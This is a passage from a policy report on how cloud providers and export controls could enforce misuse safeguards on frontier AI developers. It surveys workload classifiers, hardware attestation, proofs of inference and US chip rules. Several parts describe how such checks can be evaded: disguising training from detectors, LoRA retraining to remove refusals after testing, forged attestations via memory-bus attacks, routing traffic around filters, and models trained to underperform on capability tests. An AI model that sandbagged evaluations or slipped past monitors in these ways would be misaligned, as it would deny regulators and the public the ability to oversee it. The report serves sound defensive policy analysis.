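Published criteria would have made the complaint about Anthropic's conduct in the press irrelevant, because they would list only required safeguards. But they would not have stopped Hegseth's post, which cited no law. Suppliers would need a separate rule allowing them to ignore, without penalty, any demand that is not a formal order.

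An appeal after a shutdown is too slow to be a developer's main protection. Anthropic waited about a month for its first injunction and six months for a ruling on the merits. A developer that lost its computing for a month would be unable to serve its customers, many of whom could switch to a competitor immediately. A shutdown should therefore normally require a judge's approval in advance. In an emergency, the government could act first, under an order that expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it.

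How well court approval protects a developer depends on the legal standard the judge applies. The two courts in the Anthropic dispute considered much the same events under different laws and disagreed. If a statute allowed a shutdown whenever an official reasonably feared harm to national security, judges might approve nearly every request. The statute would be much harder to abuse if officials had to show that the developer lacked a listed safeguard and that a milder measure would not work. One of the laws the Pentagon used already required it to consider less intrusive measures, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had flouted this requirement and other safeguards.

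Independent certifiers could judge safeguards instead of the provider or politicians. But if developers chose and paid the certifiers, they would have a conflict of interest, since a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. A regulator could instead assign certifiers at random and pay them from a common levy on developers. The government would still control accreditation, so the law would also have to protect certifiers from dismissal over unwelcome decisions.

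## Which safeguards a compute provider could verify

Someone has to check whether developers meet safeguard requirements. A compute provider can check some things easily because it owns the machines and sends the bills. But most of its records are about the customer and the hardware, with very few about the model.

### What a provider sees at each level

Heim and colleagues sorted this information into five levels, drawing on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six commercial providers.

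| Level | Examples | Does the provider have it? | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Names, billing address, payment details, places from which users log in | Yes | Give false details |
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Reshape the job, at some cost in speed |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Reshape the job, at some cost in speed |
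| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Withhold it |

Most misuse safeguards are in the bottom row of the table. The table describes companies that rent out chips, but companies that host models on their own platforms can see more.

### Telling training from serving

A provider can enforce a rule on training only if it knows when a customer is training. Frontier training usually has a recognisable pattern, in which tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular bursts, and send little to the internet. A cluster that serves a chatbot exchanges data with the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with its users' activity.

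Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that had told AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, using records of over 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. They warned against expecting the same accuracy in a commercial data centre, because researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The people running the jobs in these studies also had no reason to disguise them. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers against deliberate disguise.

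Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since run such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Once a second, they collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. The disguises included padding the training with idle time, imitating cryptocurrency mining, and hiding weight updates among long stretches of inference.

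The classifier was right 95.2 percent of the time on average against a kind of disguise that was new to it. The detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader had studied the classifier's internal workings. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it, although the largest test used only eight chips.

Whoever controls a machine's software can forge these readings. A cloud customer usually doesn't have that control, but a company that owns its chips does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a sensor around the power supply of an Nvidia H200. From five seconds of electric current, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which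 slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. They tested each disguise on a detector that had learned only from the other three, and it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time.

In both studies, the hardest disguise to detect involved low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves most of the model unchanged. The evader ran these small updates between ordinary requests. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent once they added a rule that flagged the brief dip in power during each update. Nobody would build a frontier model from scratch this way, but a developer could use a small amount of this kind of retraining to remove a model's refusals after a regulator had tested it.

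A provider could instead ask customers what they are running, then check whether the chips are doing something else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current of one chip while it did permitted work, then flagged readings that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

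The method also depends on a calibration recording that contains only permitted work. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to a recording of about 28 minutes, detection of one kind of hidden training dropped to zero, and no alarm warned the verifier.

Some honest customers will be hard to classify too. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, a model generates many answers between updates to its weights, so a training run can spend much of its time on inference.

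### Estimating how much computing a customer used

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a job has consumed. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the customer achieves 40 percent of that:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider knows the number of chips and the length of the rental from its bills, but it has to assume or measure the other two figures, which make a large difference. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in an 8-bit number format, so a customer that trained that way at the same utilisation would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is over the 10²⁶ threshold in the proposals for cloud providers, while the first estimate is well under it.

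Measurements from the machines can narrow the range. Heim and colleagues suggest reading the chips' performance counters or inferring the number of operations from the flow of data to and from memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

Even an exact total would not show how the customer divided the compute. The 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have gone into one large model or thirty experiments. Records of which machines exchanged data help, since machines that never communicated cannot have worked on the same training run. Without those records, the total is only an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. Compute accounting is therefore better at showing that a customer used too little compute for a rule to apply than at showing that it trained one very large model.

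### Attesting which program is running

Chip makers already sell hardware that could show a provider something about a customer's software without revealing all of it. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that hides a program and its data from everyone else, including the owner of the machine. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running, in three steps:

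1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. The program runs, and the hardware signs a report that contains the hash. The report can also include a hash of the request and the answer.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the program's hash with the hash of the version it expects.

The verifier learns which program ran, but has to know beforehand what that program does. Somebody must therefore publish the program or inspect it.

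*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware attestation to link a model to its test results. An auditor loads the test into a sealed environment and the developer loads the model, so neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score. A second attestation later shows users that the model they are using is the one that got that score.

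The prototype ran a small Llama model on an ordinary processor. It produced only about two tokens (word fragments) a second and cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal amount.

Schnabl and colleagues noted that sealed environments could not yet span several GPUs. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips extend the protection to the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language-model jobs slow down very little in sealed environments.

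Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used hardware to attest that an AI agent's answers had passed through a filter. They ran a public filtering program and the developer's private agent in a sealed environment, and the hardware signed each filtered answer. Filtering and generating answers took 25 to 38 percent longer than without the sealed environment, and each signature added about a tenth of a second. In tests, verification detected every attempt to alter the program, the signed report or the answer.

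In this experiment, both the agent's language model and the one that judged whether content was safe ran on outside services, not in the sealed environment. The program called these services over the internet. The attestation showed that the program had made the calls, but a verifier still had to trust the companies running those services.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) ran an agent's models on an H100 in its sealed mode. Because a sealed environment does not by itself make a model comply with anything, they added a separate program that checks each action before it is taken against a list of permitted actions and applicable regulations, then records the verdict for regulators. Attestation added less than 1 percent to the running time. The prototype used European and American rules on personal and medical data, so it doesn't show how well such a program would recognise help with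 a weapon.

Physical access is the main weakness of all these systems. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker plugs a small device between a computer's memory and its socket to extract secrets. An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge any attestation. Preventing these attacks would require changes to the processors, but guarding the data centre makes the attacks much harder.

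This protects a cloud provider from its customers, who cannot bring such a device into its data centre. It helps less with Google, Meta or SpaceX, which control both the model and the data centre. A dishonest customer might also extract a key from a machine elsewhere and use it to sign a false report. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestations do not normally show which provider's machine produced them. To address this, a provider could check the processor's identifying number against a list of its own machines.

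### Proving which model gave an answer

Cryptography can do part of this verification without trusted hardware. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. For a given prompt and answer, the developer then computes a proof that those weights produce that answer from that prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof also reveals nothing else about them, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

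These proofs used to be impractical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes a method that takes milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the model's weights, which few developers of closed models would accept.

By November 2026, proofs had become much cheaper. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost about 6 cents. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

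Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters. Its proving time is 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). By default, each proof covers a single token of the answer.

Proving every answer would take too much computing, but spot checks would not. If a developer had to prove one answer in a thousand, and each proof took 50 times the computing normally needed for an answer, its total computing would rise by 5 percent. The developer must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, or it could use the approved model for those and another model for the rest.

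Another drawback of both Sable and FlashProve is that the developer has to serve a version of the model rebuilt to use whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version chose the same next token as the original at 86 percent of positions in a standard test. FlashProve-Next, Song's own design, does not change the developer's ordinary serving software and checks a random sample of the computation. It is at an earlier stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds. Its default setting would also let the developer fake just under half of the computation undetected.

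All three systems prove which model produced an answer, but not that a separate filter checked it. Song leaves external classifiers out of the scope of the first version of FlashProve-Next, though a developer could publish a separate commitment for a filter and prove its output the same way.

### The eight safeguards one by one

The table shows how these methods apply to the eight minimum safeguards, assuming that the provider rents out chips and does not run the developer's model itself.

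| Safeguard | Evidence | Available without reading code or data? | What would change that | How a dishonest customer could defeat the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of hazardous data | Records of training files | No | Attested or proved training | Reword the material, or add it in a later run |
| Refusal training | Answers to test requests | Only once the provider can use the model | An attested test tied to the weights | Retrain after the test |
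| Dangerous-capability tests | A tester's report | The report only | An attested test | Make the model underperform |
| Security of weights | Guards, firewalls, access records | Partly | Outside inspection and trial break-ins | Keep a poorly guarded copy elsewhere |
| Limits on release | Public download sites | Only after release | Little, since the developer can keep a copy | Publish from another location |
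| User identity checks | The developer's customer records | No | Audits and test accounts | Accept forged documents or use a lax reseller |
| Input and output filters | The filter program, its records and test requests | Only by sending test requests | Attestation of the filter | Send some traffic around it |
| Account monitoring | Alerts and suspensions | No | Audits and test accounts | Ignore the alerts or let banned users return |

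A provider has more first-hand evidence about the **security of weights** than about any other safeguard, because it supplies the locks, guards and firewalls. The developer decides which of its staff can open the files, so the provider sees only part of the protection. Providers also measure how much data leaves a cluster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a sudden transfer of that size might indicate theft. But developers routinely move weights between data centres, so the provider would need to know which transfers to expect.

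**Limits on releasing weights** are harder to verify. Before a release, a provider has only the developer's promise. It learns of the release when everyone else does, and by then people have copied the weights. Sealed hardware could stop anyone from copying weights out of a particular cluster, but a developer that intends to publish them can keep another copy elsewhere.

Network records alone can't verify **exclusion of hazardous data**, because they show how much data entered a cluster but not what it contained. An attested training program could list a hash of every file, but rewording the hazardous text would defeat this list as easily as FlexHEG's. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends zero-knowledge proofs of training to models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, the main proving work took about 131 seconds for a challenge of 512 tokens, while frontier models train on trillions. Even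 a perfect record from one provider would miss material that the developer added later on another company's chips.

**Refusal training** can be checked through the model's behaviour. Once a model is public, a compute provider, like anyone else, can send it harmful requests and see whether it refuses. Before release, the provider would need a test result from someone with access to the model. The design by Schnabl and colleagues helps detect retraining after the test, because new weights have a new hash. If the law required a matching hash before a provider supplied chips for serving, the developer would have to have the retrained model tested again.

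Attestation can show that a **dangerous-capability test** took place, on which model, and with what score, but not whether the score reflects the model's full ability. A developer could train the model to do badly on questions about pathogens, or submit it without the tools that make it most capable, and the hardware would still sign the misleading result. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping their questions secret, which Schnabl and colleagues' design allows, and by trying to bring out hidden abilities through further training.

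A chip provider can observe almost nothing about **identity checks on users**. The developer keeps the documents, and its traffic with users is normally encrypted. An auditor could examine a sample of accounts or try to open one with false papers. This is slow, but bank auditors do similar work.

**Filters** suit attestation better, because a filter is a program with a definite hash, but it is hard to make sure that all traffic passes through it. A signature on one answer doesn't show whether unsigned answers were filtered. A developer could send most requests through the approved filter and serve favoured customers from another cluster that it had declared as research. The cruder records help here, because a research cluster that exchanges data with thousands of outside addresses all day looks like a serving cluster, and the provider could ask why.

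**Account monitoring** depends partly on what people do over days or weeks. An attested program could show that software raised an alert, but not that an employee read it and suspended the account. The best evidence would probably come from auditors who open accounts, pose as users seeking harmful help, and measure how long the developer takes to stop them.

A provider that hosts the model on its own platform has direct evidence about all three safeguards in the serving system, but it still has to rely on tests for the safeguards a developer builds in during training.

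### Checking a certificate and checking a safeguard

Under most of these proposals, a provider would ask for a certificate from someone who had examined the developer's safeguards (the next section covers who that would be under the proposed laws). Using records the provider already has, a clerk could confirm that the issuer signed the certificate, that it has not expired, that the name on it matches the customer's verified identity, and that it covers the amount of computing the customer wants.

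Hardware attestation could make the certificate more useful. If the certificate listed hashes of the approved weights and filter, a developer would have to show through attestation that its serving machines were running both. The provider would then know which model and filter were in service, but not whether the filter was effective.

Jin and colleagues measured how large that gap can be on a set of real chatbot conversations. The filter they used caught 54 percent of the unsafe material, and 59 percent of the items it flagged were actually unsafe. An attestation of that filter would be accurate even though the filter missed almost half of the unsafe material. Their design also requires the filter to be public, so a malicious developer can test different wordings against it until one gets through. For these reasons, they warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

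Testing a safeguard requires people who try to defeat it. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get harmful help and all of them fail, they can be 95 percent confident that such attempts succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But even at a success rate of 1 percent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The result also applies only to the methods the testers tried, and it could stop being valid once someone finds a new way past the filters.

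A cloud provider is poorly suited to testing a model's safeguards. It would need specialists in biology and computer security, and permission to test the product of a customer that may also be a competitor. A government institute or an accredited company could do the testing instead, and the provider could supply evidence that the tested model is the one in use.

Updates would complicate this arrangement. Developers often change their models and filters, sometimes to fix a flaw that an attacker has just found, and every change produces a new hash. If each new hash needed a full round of tests, a developer might have to leave a known flaw in place for weeks while waiting for approval. A regulator could let developers install filter updates immediately and test them afterwards, but changes to the weights would probably have to wait for new tests.

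## What conditions governments have attached to chips and cloud access

Since 2022 the United States has attached a growing number of conditions to sales of AI chips, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that customers rent over the internet. Chip sellers and some cloud companies now have to check who their customers are, count what they supply and turn some buyers away. Officials have justified these rules partly by the danger that AI will help people build weapons or attack computer networks, but the rules mostly concern who the buyer is, where the chips are and how they are secured.

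The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued all five of the measures in the table.

| Measure | Who had to comply | Main requirement | Term closest to a misuse safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer identification (proposed January 2024) | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Verify foreign customers | Reports on foreign customers' large training runs |
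| Validated data centres (October 2024) | Foreign data centres that wanted easier access to chips | Pass a security review | Physical and digital security |
| AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Chip exporters, large buyers and holders of advanced closed weights | Licences worldwide, with caps by country | Secure storage of weights |
| Chip sales to China (January 2026) | Exporters and their Chinese buyers | Customer checks, chip tests and a volume cap | Limits on passing on weights trained with the chips |
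| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Chip exporters and data centres abroad | A licence before serving certain foreign companies at scale | None in the bureau's summary |

### Identifying foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version of the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had published three months earlier. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted accounts belonging to particular people or countries.

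The proposal picked out models by their potential for misuse, which none of the later chip rules does. But providers would only have had to report these models to the government, so a foreign customer could still have trained one without any safeguards. The proposal did not cover American customers.

The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports on his first day back. The identity checks rested on a different order, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

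### Approving data centres in advance

In October 2024 the bureau opened its "validated end user" programme to data centres in countries that needed a licence for AI chips, except countries under an American arms embargo. An operator that passed the review could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return it accepted security conditions and inspections by American officials.

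This is closer to a condition of service than an ordinary export licence is, because the operator has to keep meeting the conditions to stay in the programme. A government could add a safeguard requirement to such a list fairly easily, but it would have difficulty identifying the right company to hold to it. One firm may own a data centre's building, another may own the chips, and a third may control access to them. The bureau later decided that the owner of the chips must apply and that a separate operator needs approval too, but the developer whose model runs there may be a different company.

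### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the most ambitious of the five measures, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country and the amount of computing power.

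Export rules measure a chip's speed in total processing performance (TPP), which combines the number of operations per second with the precision of the numbers:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, is consistent with this figure and equates the rule's basic country quota of 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

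Companies based in eighteen partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau stayed under the existing restrictions. Everyone else faced limits, given here in H100s:

- A single buyer could receive about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.
- Licensed sales to any one country could total about 50,000 chips from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government gave security assurances.
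- An approved data-centre company could install about 40,000 chips per country at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027.

The bureau set approved companies' computing limits about a year behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. One reason for the delay was to allow "the development of safety mitigations" before the newest models spread abroad. But nobody had to develop any, and a company that stayed within its limit could train a model without safeguards.

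The partner countries' certification required chip buyers to promise not to rent out enough cloud capacity to train one of the most advanced models to companies from outside the partner group. The chip seller passed this legal condition on frontier training down to the cloud provider, much as supporters of a safeguard requirement propose. The condition depended on where the cloud customer was based, so a developer from a partner country could rent the capacity whatever its safeguards.

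The rule was also the first in American export law to control model weights directly. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In riskier countries, the weights would have to stay in facilities with strong security. Weight security is one of the eight candidate safeguards, so these controls covered part of a minimum standard.

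It left the more common routes to misuse open, because the bureau exempted open-weight models and placed no new restrictions on access through apps or programming interfaces. A developer would have needed a licence to store its model's weights in a guarded data centre in Brazil, but not to publish them for anyone to download or to answer harmful requests from Brazilian users over the internet. The exemptions make more sense given the bureau's aim, which was to keep the most advanced models away from rival states.

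Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The episode suggests that a worldwide licensing scheme can lose political support quickly, but it is poor evidence of how well one would work, because companies never had to comply.

### Customer checks and a volume cap for China

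In January 2026 the administration loosened its restrictions on chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

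The exporter had to certify that its shipments would not delay American customers' orders. For each product, it could ship China and Macau no more than half the computing power it had shipped to American customers. For example, if Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send at most 300,000 to China.

The exporter also had to describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checked its own cloud customers. It had to name any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, and confirm that the chips were not for military use or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.

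The ban on weapons uses is a limited safeguard against misuse because it covers only the purposes of the parties to the sale and the people they let use the chips. A Chinese company could truthfully confirm that it had no interest in biological weapons and still offer the public a chatbot that helps anyone who asks about them.

A condition on model weights comes closer to a safeguard against misuse. A buyer that rents out the chips must get the bureau's agreement before transferring weights trained on them to any user not named in the licence application. It also may not give military or weapons-related users remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. Its cloud customers must follow the same conditions.

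Read literally, the first of these would stop a cloud customer from publishing its weights, because a licence application could not name everyone who would receive them. The chip licence would then impose another of the eight safeguards, a limit on releasing weights, on developers who often publish theirs. But the rule does not mention open-weight release, and the bureau had said in the Diffusion Rule that it generally does not require licences for exporting open weights. It is therefore uncertain how far officials would enforce the literal reading.

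The rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of the chips before each shipment to confirm that they are no faster than the application states. The laboratory can have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee, and the bureau can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason. This is a working model for the independent certifiers that a safeguard scheme would need, but their job would be much harder because a model's resistance to misuse depends on who is attacking it, whereas a chip's speed is fixed and a laboratory can measure it in an afternoon. The exporter also chooses and pays the laboratory, which creates a conflict of interest that assigning laboratories at random would avoid.

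### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 opinion in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The bureau confirmed that position in 2014.

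The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrowed the gap considerably. It is an "interim final rule", which applies immediately while the public comments on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The rule still does not treat renting out a chip as an export. It regulates what happens to the chip itself. A company now needs a licence to export a chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows that the chip will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, China among them. ("Embargoed countries" below includes Macau.)

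A change in how a chip is used can also count as a transfer. A data centre operator that bought chips years ago for local customers needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese developer, even if it had no part in the original export. The bureau has therefore changed the terms for chips already installed abroad. This addresses the weakness that Heim and Egan saw in chip controls, that the exporting government cannot change the terms after the sale.

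### Where the threshold falls

The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's guide. Dividing by the H100's rating gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian company with 20,000 H100s rents 700 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 700 chips total 11.1 million TPP, so the company doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule. Renting the developer another 100 would raise the total to 12.6 million, and the company would then need a licence.

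That threshold is low compared with earlier proposals. The 10²⁶ FLOP training run in Heim and Egan's scheme needed at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, over sixty times as many chips. A later section considers what 760 chips can train or serve. The threshold also measures capacity rather than total use, so a provider can calculate a customer's capacity from the number and type of chips in the contract, without estimating how heavily the customer uses them. The provider also doesn't need to find out whether the customer is training a model or running one, because the rule covers both.

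Because newer chips are faster, it will take fewer of them each year to reach the same threshold. Nvidia's B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, so roughly 330 would reach it.

A customer might try to stay below the threshold by renting from several places. The rule counts "linked" data centres together if they are networked to share work as a single system. But a developer that rented 700 chips from each of five unconnected companies could have 3,500 in total without any company exceeding the threshold. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would have compared customer lists to detect this. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from embargoed countries separate, and describes the method of adding up capacity as a key issue for public comment.

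### Exceptions, existing customers and five more countries

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people, because the bureau judged that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Enforcing this exception requires knowing what the chips are used for. Recommender systems also need training, so a check that only separates training from inference would not show whether a customer was training a recommender system or a language model. A data centre could ask the customer, but the customer has an obvious reason to describe its work as recommendation.

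Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold to companies from embargoed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That could be a serious penalty for a data centre that needs new chips to stay competitive, but it would matter less to one that can manage with the chips it has.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says are monthly. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip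 rules.

The rule also requires chip manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips for data centres unless they can show otherwise. The bureau has given them fewer ways to show this when the designer is from a country that faces a licence requirement. A manufacturer such as TSMC therefore has to consider who designed a chip and which country controls that company before shipping it. No comparable rule requires it to ask how the designer's customers protect their models from misuse.

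The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on closed weights. The repeal changes little in practice because the government had never enforced that control, but it removes the only general American export rule designed to protect model weights in their own right. Officials can still restrict a particular model in other ways, as they did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

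### Whether the same powers could carry a safeguard condition

Officials review applications under the November rule case by case, so they could let a Singaporean data centre serve a Chinese developer only if the developer kept filters on its model, and refuse to renew the licence if the developer removed them. The bureau's stated reasons would support such a condition, because it wants to prevent the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction more effective and to attack computer networks, and safeguards would reduce some of that danger.

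The power has two limits that matter for a minimum standard. Like any export licence, it does not apply to chips that companies buy or rent inside the United States. The November rule also concerns only companies from embargoed countries, so a British or Emirati developer with no safeguards could rent 100,000 chips without needing a licence under its remote-access provisions.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the bureau clearer authority over cloud services by letting it regulate remote access to controlled chips directly instead of through the movement or use of the hardware. That would make the November rule easier to defend if a company challenged it in court. The act would not extend export law to American developers in the United States.

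The other problem is that the rules keep changing. The government issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. It eased sales to China in January 2026, while members of Congress were pushing to restrict remote access. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from a team that studies chip controls at the Institute for Security and Technology, described these as mixed signals. By November the administration had tightened the rules again. Few companies would redesign their safeguards to meet a licence condition they expected the next policy change to remove.

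### Whether there is a safeguard standard to enforce

A cloud provider can check a certificate only if somebody issues one. The laws that regulate frontier developers do not yet provide anything equivalent.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons. They must follow the framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. Each developer chooses its own tests and safeguards and decides whether to use outside testers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not require official approval before a model is released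 or give officials power to block one.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, and it allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not set a pass mark, such as the share of harmful requests that a model must refuse, and the Commission does not certify models as safe enough to serve.

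In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic has been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that month that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part to make it more precise.

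A court order would protect developers against sudden action like that which Anthropic suffered in 2026. But proof of imminent catastrophe is a poor test for a minimum standard, because a developer with a weak filter can attract everyone looking for harmful help even if it is not about to cause a catastrophe.

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires a company that only rents out chips to check its customers' safeguards. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, that bought enough computing to train a covered model. Operators would also have needed the ability to shut down that customer's work promptly. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left those provisions out.

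A provider could still make some use of SB 53 by refusing to supply any large developer that had not published its framework. An employee could check this in a few minutes. The check would identify developers that ignored the law completely, but it would do little about a developer that published a weak framework and followed it.

To set a stronger condition, a government would have to decide what a model must withstand, appoint people to test it, and give them a way to record the result that a chip seller or cloud company could verify. The approved laboratories in the export rules, and the certificates that accompany each sale, are useful precedents for the last two steps. Deciding what a model must withstand is the hardest step and has the fewest precedents.

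### Enforcement capacity

Even the existing rules, which mostly concern identity and location, are hard to enforce. The November rule depends on what a company knows about its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a subsidiary in a third country and a reseller in a fourth. The data centre must investigate such arrangements, but it loses business if it finds a problem.

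The bureau has also been lenient with past violations, perhaps because strict enforcement would be very disruptive. In guidance of 31 May 2026, it confirmed that companies with parents in embargoed countries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that, until further notice, the guidance does not require data centres to stop using chips they may have received without a valid licence.

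An agency that hesitates to switch off chips obtained without a licence might be even more reluctant to switch chips off because of a disputed judgement about a filter, especially if doing so would interrupt a popular service.

The November rule's origin may add to the difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The bureau's licensing officers will still have to interpret the threshold, decide what counts as a recommender system and process the applications.

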